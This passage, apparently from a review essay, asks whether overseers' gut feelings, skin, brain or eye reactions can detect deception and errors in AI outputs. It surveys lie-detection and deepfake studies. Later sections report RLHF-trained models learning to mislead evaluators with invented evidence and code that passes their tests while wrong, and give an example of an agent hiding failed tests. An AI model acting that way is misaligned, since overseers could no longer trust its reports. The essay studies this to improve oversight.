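Reinhard and colleagues proposed adding unconscious processes to police training manuals, which Moi and Shanks called premature. Telling the overseers of an AI system to trust their gut, or to do a puzzle before giving a verdict, would also be premature. The best estimate of the benefit is about zero. Written statements are the closest match to a chatbot's answers. In Wu and colleagues' study, distracted observers judged them correctly 58% of the time and deliberating observers 63%, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

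These experiments don't show that careful review is useless either. The observers couldn't check the strangers' stories. They could only think back over them or, at best, take a second look. Levine expects deliberation to help when the content of a statement can be compared with known facts, and says that nearly all the recent methods that improved lie detection relied on deliberation. An overseer can often make such comparisons by looking up a citation, running the code or asking the system a follow-up question whose answer the overseer already knows.

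A gut feeling might still help overseers decide which outputs to check first. For that, it would only have to be right somewhat more often than chance, and a developer could test whether it is by having overseers record a quick first impression before they begin checking.

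## Observers' skin and blood vessels

A gut feeling may come with physical changes that a sensor can record. When something alarms people, their sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, makes them sweat and narrows the blood vessels in their fingers. Sweat helps the skin conduct electricity, and reduced blood flow cools the fingers. Researchers can look for these signs of alarm with electrodes, thermometers, thermal cameras, or light sensors that track the volume of blood under the skin.

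None of these reactions is specific to lies. *Registered report* (Van ’t Veer, Stel and colleagues, 2014) lists other things that cool people's fingers, including threatening personal questions, electric shocks, the shower scene in *Psycho* and the noise of a ruler slapping a table. Fingers also take about 17 seconds on average to react, so their temperature can't show which sentence of a story was false.

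### Lies as threats

The tipping point framework, which ten Brinke and colleagues proposed in 2016, predicts that lies will also set off these reactions. Acting on a lie can endanger a person's health, safety or social standing, so people should have evolved to react to lies as they do to other threats. The framework also holds that, because accusing someone is risky, suspicion stays mostly unconscious until being fooled would do more harm than making an accusation. At that point, people's judgments about who is lying should become more accurate.

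The framework therefore predicts people's judgments about who is lying as well as their physical reactions. People should detect more lies when they are in danger, or when accusing someone would have few bad consequences for them. Ten Brinke and colleagues also predict better lie detection in people who are hungry, short of sleep or unable to get to a toilet.

Some of the evidence they cite has simpler explanations. In one study, members of a group did not suspect that there was a traitor among them, but when they learned after the group had broken up that there had been one, they identified the traitor with 66% accuracy. Perhaps they had known unconsciously, but they could also have worked it out afterward from their memories. In another study, reminding people of their own death, in addition to stressing the importance of honesty, raised the share of lies they detected from 49% to 58%.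 But people may have just become more willing to say "lie", and ten Brinke and colleagues accept that changes in the two costs are likely to affect this bias too.

One proposed source of observers' bodily reactions is the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats. In several brain-imaging studies, it was more active when people watched lies than when they watched truths. But in one of these studies, the difference appeared only when people watched a video of themselves being deceived, not when the victim was someone else. An overseer who reviews a chatbot's answers to other people's questions is also watching for lies told to someone else, as are the observers in most lie detection experiments.

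#### Street and Vadillo's objections

In their 2017 commentary, Street and Vadillo object that the participants in the brain-imaging studies knew they might see deception. The researchers had asked them to judge who was lying, and their judgments were sometimes 100% accurate. The brain activity could just have accompanied those conscious judgments. Some of the animal research that ten Brinke and colleagues cite doesn't concern lie detection. In one study, dogs that had seen where food was hidden ignored a person who pointed to the wrong container, which may only mean that dogs trust what they have seen more than a person's pointing.

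Street and Vadillo also argue that the framework's central claim can't be tested. Ten Brinke and colleagues list dozens of predictions, but confirming them wouldn't show that a reaction was unconscious, and the framework doesn't define "unconscious". If social exclusion made people better at detecting lies, for example, conscious vigilance would explain it equally well. There is also little reason for the suspicion to be unconscious, because people can avoid the consequences of an accusation by keeping their thoughts to themselves.

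Another objection is that the framework contradicts itself. It predicts that people will detect fewer lies when an accusation could damage a relationship, yet ten Brinke and colleagues cite evidence that people who are anxious about their relationships detect more. They could reply that anxious people have more to lose from being deceived. But if a researcher can decide after the experiment whether the accusation or the deception would have done more harm, the framework can fit almost any result.

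These are strong objections to the claim about the unconscious, but they don't affect the simpler prediction that observers' bodies will react differently, on average, to lies and truths. Several teams have tested that prediction.

### Finger temperature with and without a warning

Van ’t Veer, Gallucci and colleagues tested whether people's fingers become colder while they watch a liar (*Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, 2015). Reviewers approved the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers collected the data, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The results cover 155 observers, after the researchers excluded another 36, mostly because they knew someone in the videos.

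Each observer wore a small temperature sensor on a finger and watched a nature film for eight minutes while the reading settled. They then watched four three-minute videos of people who were either lying or telling the truth about their identity. Observers watched the first two without knowing that lies were involved, then rated how likeable and trustworthy each person was and said whether the person was telling the truth. These questions also warned observers that people in the last two videos might be lying.

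| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Finger temperature for liars, relative to truth tellers | 0.10°C warmer | 0.08°C colder |
| Truth tellers judged truthful | 73.3% | 78.1% |
| Liars judged truthful | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 52.9% | 57.4% |
| Sensitivity of verdicts (d') | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Averaged over all four videos, observers' finger temperature did not differ significantly between watching liars and watching truth tellers (p = 0.87). The reversal between the two halves of the experiment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The evidence for it was weaker in a planned additional analysis that excluded observers whose fingers hadn't reached 30°C during the nature film (p = 0.14).

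Even if the reversal is real, it doesn't fit unconscious detection well. The predicted cooling appeared only after the warning, when observers were deliberately looking for lies. Before the warning, when any detection was most likely to be unconscious, the difference was the opposite of the one predicted. The pattern looks even less reliable given an earlier pilot with 108 observers, whose fingers cooled more for truth tellers after the warning.

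In the 2015 experiment, people's skin temperature dropped by about a tenth of a degree over three minutes when they observed lies, but it also dropped when they observed truths. Ten Brinke and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that skin temperature drops when people observe lies.

The differences in the table would be hard to use in any case, because they were smaller than the difference between men and women, which was about 0.15°C. Van ’t Veer and colleagues also found that temperature predicted neither what observers said about a person nor whether they were right. Since temperature didn't predict observers' answers, any information it carried about lying would add to those answers, but this experiment gives little reason to think it carries any.

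#### Liking and trust

The ratings came closer to the researchers' predictions. On 7-point scales, observers rated liars lower than truth tellers on average, both for likeability (4.71 versus 5.07) and for trustworthiness (4.62 versus 4.97). Both differences were clearly significant, and van ’t Veer and colleagues took them as a sign of indirect deception detection. They described the accuracy of the direct verdicts as around chance.

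Here too, the contrast is misleading because one measure is reported as a percentage and the other as a significance test. Calculating from the published test statistics gives each rating a sensitivity of roughly 0.3, which corresponds to about 56% accuracy for a single person in a single video. The verdicts were right an average of 55% of the time across the two halves. Van ’t Veer and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair because observers gave yes-or-no verdicts.

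The pilot used 7-point scales for both questions and gives better support for an indirect advantage. Observers liked truth tellers more than liars (5.15 against 4.57), but rated both groups 5.10 on average for truthfulness. They answered both questions about the same people at the same point in the experiment, so the liking ratings may have captured something that the truthfulness ratings missed. The larger experiment can't test this because it dropped the graded question about truthfulness.

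### Real crimes and mock crimes

The results may be weak because nobody in these videos had much to lose. *Different physiological reactions when observing lies versus truths* (ten Brinke, Lee and Carney, 2019) reports five experiments that tested whether observers react more to lies with serious consequences.

The first experiment had 48 observers. They showed more signs of arousal and more constriction of their blood vessels when watching liars than truth tellers, but only when the videos concerned real crimes, not the mock crimes that researchers usually stage to study lying in a laboratory. The second experiment found the same reaction to real crimes in 169 observers. In the third, 71 observers watched game show contestants say whether they would cooperate in a game with a lot of money at stake, and were more aroused by those who lied. In UBC Magazine's *Mask of deception*, ten Brinke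 describes the reaction as sweating while blood moves from the hands towards the core of the body.

These are the best results so far for a bodily reaction to lies. They held up in a larger sample and then with a new set of senders. They would also explain why other researchers, most of whom used lies with nothing at stake, have found so little.

However, researchers can't decide at random who will lie about a real crime, as they can with a mock crime, and guilty and innocent people differ in more than their honesty. They have lived through different events and have different things to say, and some of those differences could disturb an observer who has no idea who is lying. The game show reduces this problem because all the contestants were talking about the same decision, but they still chose for themselves whether to lie.

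It is also unclear how useful the reaction would be for judging a single statement. With 169 observers, even a difference of about 0.2 of the standard deviation across observers would usually be statistically significant. As with the reaction times, the sensitivity for a single case would be even lower.

#### Training people to notice their bodies

The other two experiments tested whether observers could use these reactions themselves. In the first, with 428 people, ten Brinke, Lee and Carney trained some participants to pay attention to their physiological signals, and this group detected lies more accurately than a control group. The idea for the training came from the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily feelings help people make decisions. The final experiment, with 354 people, replicated the result and added a group who received bogus training. This comparison suggested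 that the improvement didn't come merely from people focusing on themselves.

If this holds up, it supports using bodily reactions but weakens the case for sensors, because people who learn to notice a reaction can report it, and a training session costs less than fitting every overseer with electrodes. The training would also need to work on material that isn't obviously dramatic. A subtly wrong answer about tax law is closer to a mock crime than to a real one, and even the original researchers found no bodily reaction to mock crimes.

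### The disputed 68%

*When the body knows* (Gunderson, ten Brinke and Sokol-Hessner, 2023) examined interoceptive accuracy, which is how well people sense what is happening inside their own bodies. According to the summary in *Truth and Trust* (Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the blood vessels of people with higher interoceptive accuracy constricted more when they encountered deception, but these people were no better at saying who was lying. *Our unconscious instinct for lies* (Spektrum der Wissenschaft, 2023) said that people's bodies react differently to lies and truths, but that people don't know how to read the signs.

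Gunderson and colleagues put the accuracy of these bodily reactions at 68%, which would be well above the usual 54% for verdicts. But Franz, Meyen and von Luxburg (2024), in *Technical comment on Gunderson, ten Brinke, and Sokol-Hessner (2023)*, objected that Gunderson and colleagues had misread an upper bound of 68% as an accuracy. Franz and von Luxburg had calculated the same kind of bound for the 2014 reaction times, using the cutoff that worked best on the data, and called it "over-optimistic".

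A small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that an observer watches four lies and four truths while a sensor measures how much the blood vessels in a finger constrict. The readings have nothing to do with lying. From the strongest constriction to the weakest, they happen to fall in this order:

lie, lie, truth, truth, truth, lie, truth, lie

A researcher who had decided in advance to call the stronger half of the readings "lies" would get two lies and two truths right, or 50%. A researcher who already knows the answers can raise the cutoff so that only the two strongest readings count as "lies", which gets two lies and all four truths right, or 75%. On eight new statements, the higher cutoff would be right half the time on average, because the readings are random.

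The order in this example isn't unusually lucky. With random readings, 40% of observers would have a cutoff that gets at least 75% right. The average for the best cutoff can be calculated exactly. If an observer sees n lies and n truths, it is:

average best accuracy = 1/2 + (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / 4n

C(2n, n) is the number of possible orders of the lies and truths. The first column of results in the table below comes from this formula. The second applies if the researcher also decides for each observer, after seeing the answers, whether strong or weak constriction counts as a sign of lying. Deciding this separately for each observer might seem reasonable, since van ’t Veer and colleagues found that the effect of lies on temperature varied between observers.

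| Statements per observer | Best cutoff | Best cutoff and best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 75% |
| 20 | 62% | 67% |
| 40 | 59% | 63% |
| 360 | 53% | 54% |

The true accuracy is 50% in every row. The inflation was modest for the reaction times because each observer had completed about 360 trials. Skin sensors need much longer for each reading, so studies that use them usually have far fewer statements. An upper bound of 68% is therefore compatible with the reactions whether or not they contain information.

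Comparing such a bound with the accuracy of verdicts is also unfair because observers apply their own cutoff when they give a yes-or-no verdict, and the researcher can't move it afterwards. If observers had rated their suspicion on a fine scale, choosing the best cutoff for each of them would have inflated the accuracy of their verdicts too.

The median split and the separate test data that Franz and von Luxburg used for the reaction times both avoid the problem. Researchers can also shuffle the labels "lie" and "truth" thousands of times and check how often the best cutoff does as well on the shuffled data as on the real data.

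### A thermal camera finds no difference

Rahal, Siebers and colleagues tested finger temperature again in *Your lies don't leave me cold* (2024), this time with a thermal camera. They filmed the fingertips of 95 observers watching people tell true or false stories about their social relationships. One of the researchers, Ilja van Beest, had also worked on the 2015 experiment.

Observers' verdicts were at chance, and their fingertip temperature did not differ significantly between lies and truths. If anything, their fingertips were slightly warmer during the lies, whereas a threat should cool them. An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect. If every observer watched both lies and truths, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.29 standard deviations across observers.

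An earlier description of the data, *Thermal imaging data capturing fingertip temperatures during observations of lies* (2021), instead reports that observers' fingertips were significantly warmer during lies and that observers liked and trusted the liars significantly more than the truth tellers. In the 2024 report, neither difference counted as evidence that observers could tell liars from truth tellers. Both reports cover the same 95 people, so the result probably depends on choices in the analysis. This is a good argument for approving the analysis beforehand, as in the 2015 experiment.

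The 2024 article also casts doubt on liking and trust as indirect measures. Observers liked and trusted the people they believed more than the people they disbelieved, even when their belief was wrong. If liking only follows belief, a developer would learn nothing from it beyond the observer's verdict. But belief probably doesn't explain all of the difference in liking in the 2015 experiment. Liking separated liars from truth tellers about as well as verdicts did there, so it would have had to follow belief almost perfectly.

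Ten Brinke, Lee and Carney could reply that stories about friends and family are low-stakes lies, so they wouldn't expect a reaction. That is a fair defence of their results, but it leaves a much narrower claim than the tipping point framework's claim that people consistently register lies in their bodies. The obvious next step is for an independent team to repeat the experiments with real crimes, using many more senders and a cutoff fixed in advance.

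### People who can feel their heartbeat

If the body reacts to lies, people who sense their bodies well should be better at using that reaction. Ten Brinke and colleagues predicted this in 2016, but Gunderson and colleagues found no improvement in verdicts. Heemskerk, Lin and colleagues, including ten Brinke, tested people of different ages for this benefit in *Interoceptive Accuracy Enhances Deception Detection in Older Adults*.

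*Interoceptive Accuracy Enhances Deception Detection with Greater Age* (Ebner, Heemskerk and Lin, 2023) describes a study of 76 young adults, aged 18 to 34, and 74 older adults, aged 53 to 82. The participants tried to count their own heartbeats, a common test of interoceptive accuracy. They also judged whether people were lying and tried to recognise phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The University of Florida (2024) reports that the older adults who were more attuned to their heartbeats did better at both detection tasks.

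The email task is closer to AI oversight than the other task, because the deception is in writing, without a face or voice to give it away. But phishing emails often contain errors that a careful reader can find, such as a false address or bad spelling, so people can detect them without relying on a bodily reaction.

The link between counting heartbeats and detecting deception could also have other causes. Counting heartbeats and reading an email closely both take concentration, so older people who concentrate better could score higher on all three tasks without using any signal from the body. Some people also do well on heartbeat counting because they know roughly how fast a resting heart beats. The training experiments of 2019 are better evidence that attending to the body helps, because the researchers decided who received the training.

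### Sensors on people reading claims

Most of this research involves watching people talk, whereas overseers of language models mostly read. Nguyen and colleagues used a sensor on the upper arm to measure skin conductance and blood volume in 28 people as they read short claims about climate change and judged whether they were true. Each person judged 24 claims, all of which they had seen for eight seconds each in an earlier part of the experiment.

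The researchers then trained four kinds of machine-learning model to tell true claims from false ones using only the sensor data. They used data from about 80% of the readers for training and the rest for testing, so nobody chose a cutoff by looking at the test readers' answers.

| Model | Accuracy from skin conductance | Accuracy from blood volume |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 65.7% | 61.1% |
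| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Simple neural network | 57.3% | 59.0% |
| Convolutional neural network | 54.5% | 54.1% |

Always answering "true" would have been right about 54% of the time, because the test data contained more true claims than false ones. The best model did better than that, and apparently better than the test readers. The published results for the different types of claim imply that the readers' own judgments were right only about 51% or 52% of the time. On its face, this kind of result would justify measuring overseers' physical reactions, since the readers' reactions seemed to be more informative than their judgments.

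The 65.7% accuracy comes from a test set of only about 143 readings from roughly six people. Its margin of error is about eight percentage points each way, and more if readings from the same person resemble each other. It is also the best of eight results, which average 59%. Picking the best of eight models inflates accuracy for the same reason as picking the best of many cutoffs, although by less.

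The models may also have learned to recognise particular claims from people's responses, rather than a reaction to falsehood. Nguyen and colleagues kept the test readers separate from the training readers, but didn't say that they kept the claims separate. If the same claims appeared in both sets, a model could have recognised some of them because a long or technical claim might produce a distinctive pattern of arousal in everyone, whether or not it is true.

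Accuracy dropped to 37% at best when the models had to identify both whether a claim was true and whether the reader believed it. Always choosing the most common of the four combinations, a true claim that the reader believed, would have scored about 32%. The models were particularly bad at recognising false claims that readers had rejected. The best model for skin conductance found only 10% of these, even though one would expect conscious disbelief to produce the clearest reaction.

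Nguyen and colleagues also describe two studies with encouraging results. Chu and colleagues found in 2021 that observers' skin conductance was related to how false a political statement was. De Filippi and colleagues found that fake news articles caused more arousal than real ones, even though readers often failed to recognise the fakes. But fake news is often written to shock, and a shocking story would raise arousal even if it were true. To separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of shock, researchers would have to match true and false texts for how surprising and emotional they are, then test the sensors on claims and readers not used to train the models.

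## Brain and eye responses to AI-made faces, voices and text

Several teams have recorded the brain activity or eye movements of people looking at, listening to or reading AI-made material. These studies are the closest anyone has come to measuring overseers' implicit reactions to AI. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage changes millisecond by millisecond through electrodes on the scalp. Some researchers compare the average recordings for real and AI-made material. Others train a decoder, a program that predicts from a single recording which kind of material the person was seeing or hearing. Only a decoder gives an accuracy that we can compare with the accuracy of people's answers.

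### Faces

*Are you for real?* (Moshel, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) compared responses to 25 realistic faces and 25 less realistic ones, all made by the AI image generator StyleGAN, with responses to 25 photographs of real people. Online, 200 people saw faces for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one was real or fake. In the laboratory, 22 students wore 64 electrodes while the same faces, mixed with pictures of cars and bedrooms, appeared at 5 or 20 images a second. The students' only task was to press a button when a circle on the screen turned red, not to look for fakes.

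For each student, the decoder learned from all the faces except one real face and one fake, then classified that pair. Its accuracy at telling realistic fakes from real faces peaked at 52.1%, about 200 milliseconds after a face appeared. The online participants were right 47% of the time. Moshel and colleagues concluded that the brain can "recognise" the difference although observers can't consciously tell the faces apart. The University of Sydney's *Your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you* (2022) suggested that security staff might one day wear EEG helmets that warn them of deepfakes.

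But the participants' answers did contain information. They called 63% of the realistic fakes and 69% of the real faces fake, a d' of about −0.17. They were swapping the labels, perhaps because some of the 25 real faces happened to look odd. Reversing every answer would have given 53% accuracy, slightly more than the decoder achieved. With the less realistic fakes, people didn't swap the labels and were right 60% of the time, while the decoder was right at most 53% of the time.

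The comparison is not quite fair to the decoder, because the images it was tested on were shown for only 33 milliseconds. Each student also saw each face 20 times at each speed. If the noise in those 20 recordings were independent, combining them would raise the decoder's accuracy from 52% to about 59%. Still, the experiment does not show that brain activity was more informative than a person's opinion. Moshel and colleagues also tested the decoder on new faces but not on new participants, so it might need separate training for each person.

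The decoder probably didn't rely on simple differences in colour or texture to detect the realistic fakes. Turning a face upside down preserves those differences but disrupts normal face perception, and the decoder could no longer detect the realistic fakes after that change. At the slower speed, it could still detect the less realistic fakes upside down, so simple image differences may have helped with those.

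Even when people respond to an AI face as a whole, they may be responding to something other than its artificial origin. *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces* (Proverbio and Dosaikina, 2026) compared average EEG responses to 220 AI faces and 220 real ones, matched for expression, hair, make-up and other features. The responses of the 26 people analysed differed between the two sets at several stages within the first half second. But a separate group of students had rated the AI faces as more attractive than the real ones (3.12 against 2.31 on a 5-point scale) and more familiar (2.70 against 2.24). Proverbio and Dosaikina think this is because image generators produce unusually symmetrical and typical faces. A real person with such a face might cause the same brain response.

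They also report that a separate group recognised only 33% of the AI faces as artificial, which they describe as well below chance. The same group called 38% of the real faces artificial, so most of the apparent failure comes from a tendency to answer "real", much like the truth bias in lie detection.

### Voices

Moshel and colleagues and Proverbio and Dosaikina each collected answers from one group of people and brain recordings from another. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected both from the same 30 listeners on the same trials. The listeners heard 297 short sentences in Mandarin. Three human speakers had recorded a third of them, and AI clones of those speakers' voices produced the rest. After each sentence, the listeners said whether the voice was human or AI.

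Participants' direct judgments had a d' between 0.27 and 0.51, depending on the type of voice, which corresponds to 55% to 60% accuracy. The decoder, which used the voltage pattern across 61 electrodes at one moment at a time, stayed at about 50%. Here the direct judgments were clearly better than the implicit reaction. In two EEG experiments on masked priming, direct answers were also more sensitive to the masked stimuli than brain responses were.

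Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that brains can pick up what listeners can't report. They played the listeners 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", then tested them on new sentences. The listeners' d' rose slightly, but not significantly. A separate analysis measured how brain activity followed the changing loudness of the speech. On average, this differed between the types of voice after the training but not before it.

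This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Yang and colleagues didn't directly compare these differences before and after the training. The listeners also had some ability to recognise human speech before training, with a d' of 0.38, almost nine times its standard error. The clones had slightly weaker fluctuations in loudness at around 5 to 12 per second, so the brain activity may have reflected only a difference in the sound.

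*Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* (Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues, 2024) controlled for the sound more carefully. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to scan 25 people who had learned to recognise four men's voices. They matched natural voices to the right man with 87% accuracy and cloned voices with 69%. They also heard the same recordings while judging whether the words matched, a task in which the speaker's identity didn't matter.

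The auditory cortex, which processes sound, was more active for clones than for natural voices. This difference didn't clearly depend on the task, which suggests it was a response to the clones' acoustic flaws. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was less active for clones only when listeners were judging who was speaking. Neither response was clearly unconscious, because the listeners also rated the clones as less natural, likeable and trustworthy. The auditory cortex distinguished clones from natural voices more strongly in listeners who found the clones less natural. The cloning software dates from 2018, and nobody asked the listeners whether a voice was real or fake.

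In *Human Brain Exhibits Distinct Patterns When Listening to Fake Versus Real Audio*, Salehi, Stefanov and Shareghi (2024) make the most favourable claim about voices. They report that fake and real audio produce distinct EEG patterns, but found no such clear patterns in the internal representations of a leading deepfake detector. They call this evidence preliminary. If it held up, brain recordings might help improve detectors.

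Machine detectors already identify synthetic voices well without using listeners' implicit reactions. In Müller's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 listeners judged recordings that included the output of 138 speech systems. They recognised 71% of the fakes and 64% of the real recordings, while a machine detector was right more than 94.5% of the time in every condition. Someone who only wants to know whether a voice is synthetic would therefore do better to analyse the recording than to measure listeners' reactions.

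### Video and eye movements

The largest gap between viewers' answers and their brain recordings is in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026). The 24 viewers watched 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds each. Some were genuine, some were deepfakes, and some showed real people who resembled a celebrity. After each clip, viewers said whether it showed a particular person, such as Barack Obama. Arisoy and colleagues counted "yes" as accepting the clip as genuine, and on that basis viewers were right 81% of the time.

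Neither the EEG of 20 of these viewers nor the eye movements of all 24 differed significantly between real and deepfake clips. Arisoy and colleagues infer that if no response occurs, defences that depend on reading human perception can't succeed "at any level of sensor quality". That goes much too far, because viewers couldn't have answered correctly so often unless their brains had registered a difference, so the EEG measures must have missed it. The main EEG measures were second-by-second estimates of how engaged or distracted a viewer was, and with 20 people the study was likely to detect only fairly large effects. The measures did differ between look-alikes and other clips, which shows that they could detect some differences, but not that they could detect subtle ones.

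Viewers' eye movements depended more on whether they thought a clip was real than on whether it was. Arisoy and colleagues' viewers looked longer at clips they judged fake, whether or not they were. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, with five-second videos from Veo 3.1, a Google video generator. Their 40 viewers identified real and AI videos with 66% accuracy. The viewers' gaze hardly differed between real and AI videos, but their eyes stopped at more points in an AI video when they mistook it for real.

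Only pupil size differed significantly depending on a video's true origin. Pupils were larger for AI videos when viewers were looking for fakes. Shi and colleagues warn that they didn't control the brightness of the videos, which also affects pupil size.

An older dataset of face-swapped videos had looked more promising. *The eyes know it* (2020) reports that 40 viewers' gaze was more spread out for real videos and more focused for fakes. However, it describes the focused gaze as occurring when viewers inferred that a video might be a forgery, which again suggests that they were responding to their own suspicion. According to Arisoy and colleagues, a decoder using the EEG from this dataset scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5.

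Believing that a face is fake can change the brain's response to it, even when the face is real. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, showed 30 people real faces and told them that some were deepfakes. The participants rated the supposedly fake smiles as less positive and took longer to evaluate them. Smiles they believed were real produced the usual early EEG responses to emotion. Overseers always know that an output comes from an AI system, and that knowledge could shape their reactions to both sound and misleading outputs.

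### Errors in an AI system's text

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to AI oversight. They had a small language model that can process images describe photographs, then selected 60 accurate sentences and 60 that contained a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false detail. Each of 27 readers looked at a photograph for six seconds, read a sentence one word at a time while 64 electrodes recorded their brain activity, and then said whether the sentence matched the photograph.

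The readers were right 84% of the time. When they noticed an error, the false word produced stronger average brain responses than correct words did, starting within about a tenth of a second. When they missed an error, the brain responses to it didn't differ significantly from those to correct words at any stage.

Zhu and colleagues then trained three kinds of decoder on single words and on whole sentences. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC differs from percent correct; in the bell-curve model, 84% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92.

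| What the decoder had to separate | Did readers' verdicts differ? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed errors and accepted sound text | Yes | 0.80–0.98 |
| Missed errors and accepted sound text | No | 0.49–0.57 |
| Noticed errors and missed errors | Yes | 0.46–0.55 |

The high scores in the top row may be weak evidence that the decoder detects errors. Zhu and colleagues left out sound sentences that readers had wrongly rejected, so readers in that comparison had answered "no" to every erroneous sentence and "yes" to every sound one. A decoder could score very well just by detecting that the reader was about to answer "no", which the developer would learn a moment later from the answer itself.

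For oversight, the most important test is whether a brain recording can distinguish errors that readers missed from correct text that they accepted. None of the decoders did this significantly better than chance. If that result is right, brain recordings would add nothing here, because they would reveal only errors that readers had already reported.

However, if missed errors produced the same brain activity as sound text, and noticed errors produced very different activity, a decoder should easily separate noticed errors from missed ones. No decoder could, probably because there was too little data. Readers caught 86% to 91% of each type of error, so a typical reader missed only about seven, too few for a decoder to learn much from. The best score for missed errors, 0.57, would correspond to about 55% accuracy, and a weak signal of that size could still exist.

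Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers may register some missed errors subconsciously. They base this on a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word, which usually grows when the word doesn't fit its context. The response didn't differ significantly between noticed and missed errors, but it also didn't differ significantly between missed errors and correct words, so it doesn't show whether readers registered the errors they missed.

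The tests of the decoders were also easier than real use would be. Zhu and colleagues tested them on new people reading the same sentences, or on the same person reading new sentences, but never on new people and new sentences together. A developer would need a decoder that works on outputs nobody has labelled.

### Synthetic, false and deceptive

Most of these experiments ask whether people react to something because it is synthetic, meaning that an AI system made it. That is a different property from being false, and both differ from being deceptive, or aimed at misleading someone. The three can occur separately:

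| Example | Synthetic | False | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI voice announces the correct platform for a train | Yes | No | No |
| A language model miscounts the dogs in a photograph | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief denies the theft in their own voice | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent reports the tests it passed and hides the ones it failed, to win approval | Yes | No | Yes |

A reaction to synthetic material could help a bank check whether a caller is real, but it can't help an overseer decide which of an AI system's outputs to trust, because all of them are synthetic. Even a perfect detector of AI-made text would give the same result for an honest report and a deceptive one.

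Zhu and colleagues' experiment does concern falsehood, but under favourable conditions, because its readers had just seen the photograph and a false word could clash with what they remembered. A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer would not experience that clash. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that detection may depend on relevant knowledge and propose testing experts in fields such as medicine and law.

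None of the experiments isolates deception by an AI system. Arisoy and colleagues cite work by Neupane and colleagues, who found different EEG responses to real and phishing websites even though users barely distinguished the two in their verdicts. Phishing sites are deceptive, but they also imitate real sites, so users may have reacted to flaws in the copy.

Suppose one language model writes a false sentence by mistake and another writes the same sentence to mislead. A reader who sees only the sentence receives the same information in both cases, so even with better sensors, the reader's reaction can't reveal which model was deceptive. Readers' reactions could help only if deceptive outputs tend to differ from honest mistakes in their wording, level of detail or what they leave out. To test this, researchers would need to collect deceptive outputs and honest errors on the same topics, equally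 plausible and equally hard to check, and compare readers' reactions with their stated suspicions.

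## People judging deceptive and persuasive language models

Several teams have asked people whether a language model's answer was right, or observed whether people acted on a wrong answer. Implicit reactions would be useful only if they improved on these direct judgments.

The experiments mostly test whether people notice that an output is misleading, not whether they can tell a lie from a mistake. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, counts an output as deceptive, intended or not, if it misleads people and they act on it in a way that benefits the system. Intent hardly matters in most of the experiments, because the researchers instructed the model to argue for wrong answers.

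### A model trained on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models without instructing them to mislead people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model to produce outputs people are likely to approve. For questions about a long passage, the reward came from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot.

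People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They saw the passage, the model's answer and its argument. The 10 students who judged the programs could run each one and write their own tests.

| Task | Time limit | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgments wrong, before → after |
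|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from ratings for this task | 3 minutes | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot ratings | 3 minutes | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Training barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved far more of its wrong answers afterward. The three-minute time limit can't explain this increase, because it was the same before and after training. It was still far too short for reading passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words.

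A better explanation is that training removed the faults evaluators had been catching. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves, defending option A at the start and option B at the end. Its wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, the arguments were more consistent, the invented evidence was more convincing, and wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

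The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, but the same pressure applies to larger ones. The model loses reward only for faults that raters notice. If a vague sense that something is off makes raters mark an answer down, training will tend to remove whatever causes that feeling. The only exception would be a reaction that never affects the rating.

### Newer models arguing for false answers

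In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money by persuading them. The persuader, human or AI, argued for the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer to the rest. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions.

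The table adds d', calculated from the group averages. Here, d' measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how willing they generally were to accept a suggestion.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when persuader was right | Accuracy when persuader was wrong | d' alone | d' with persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
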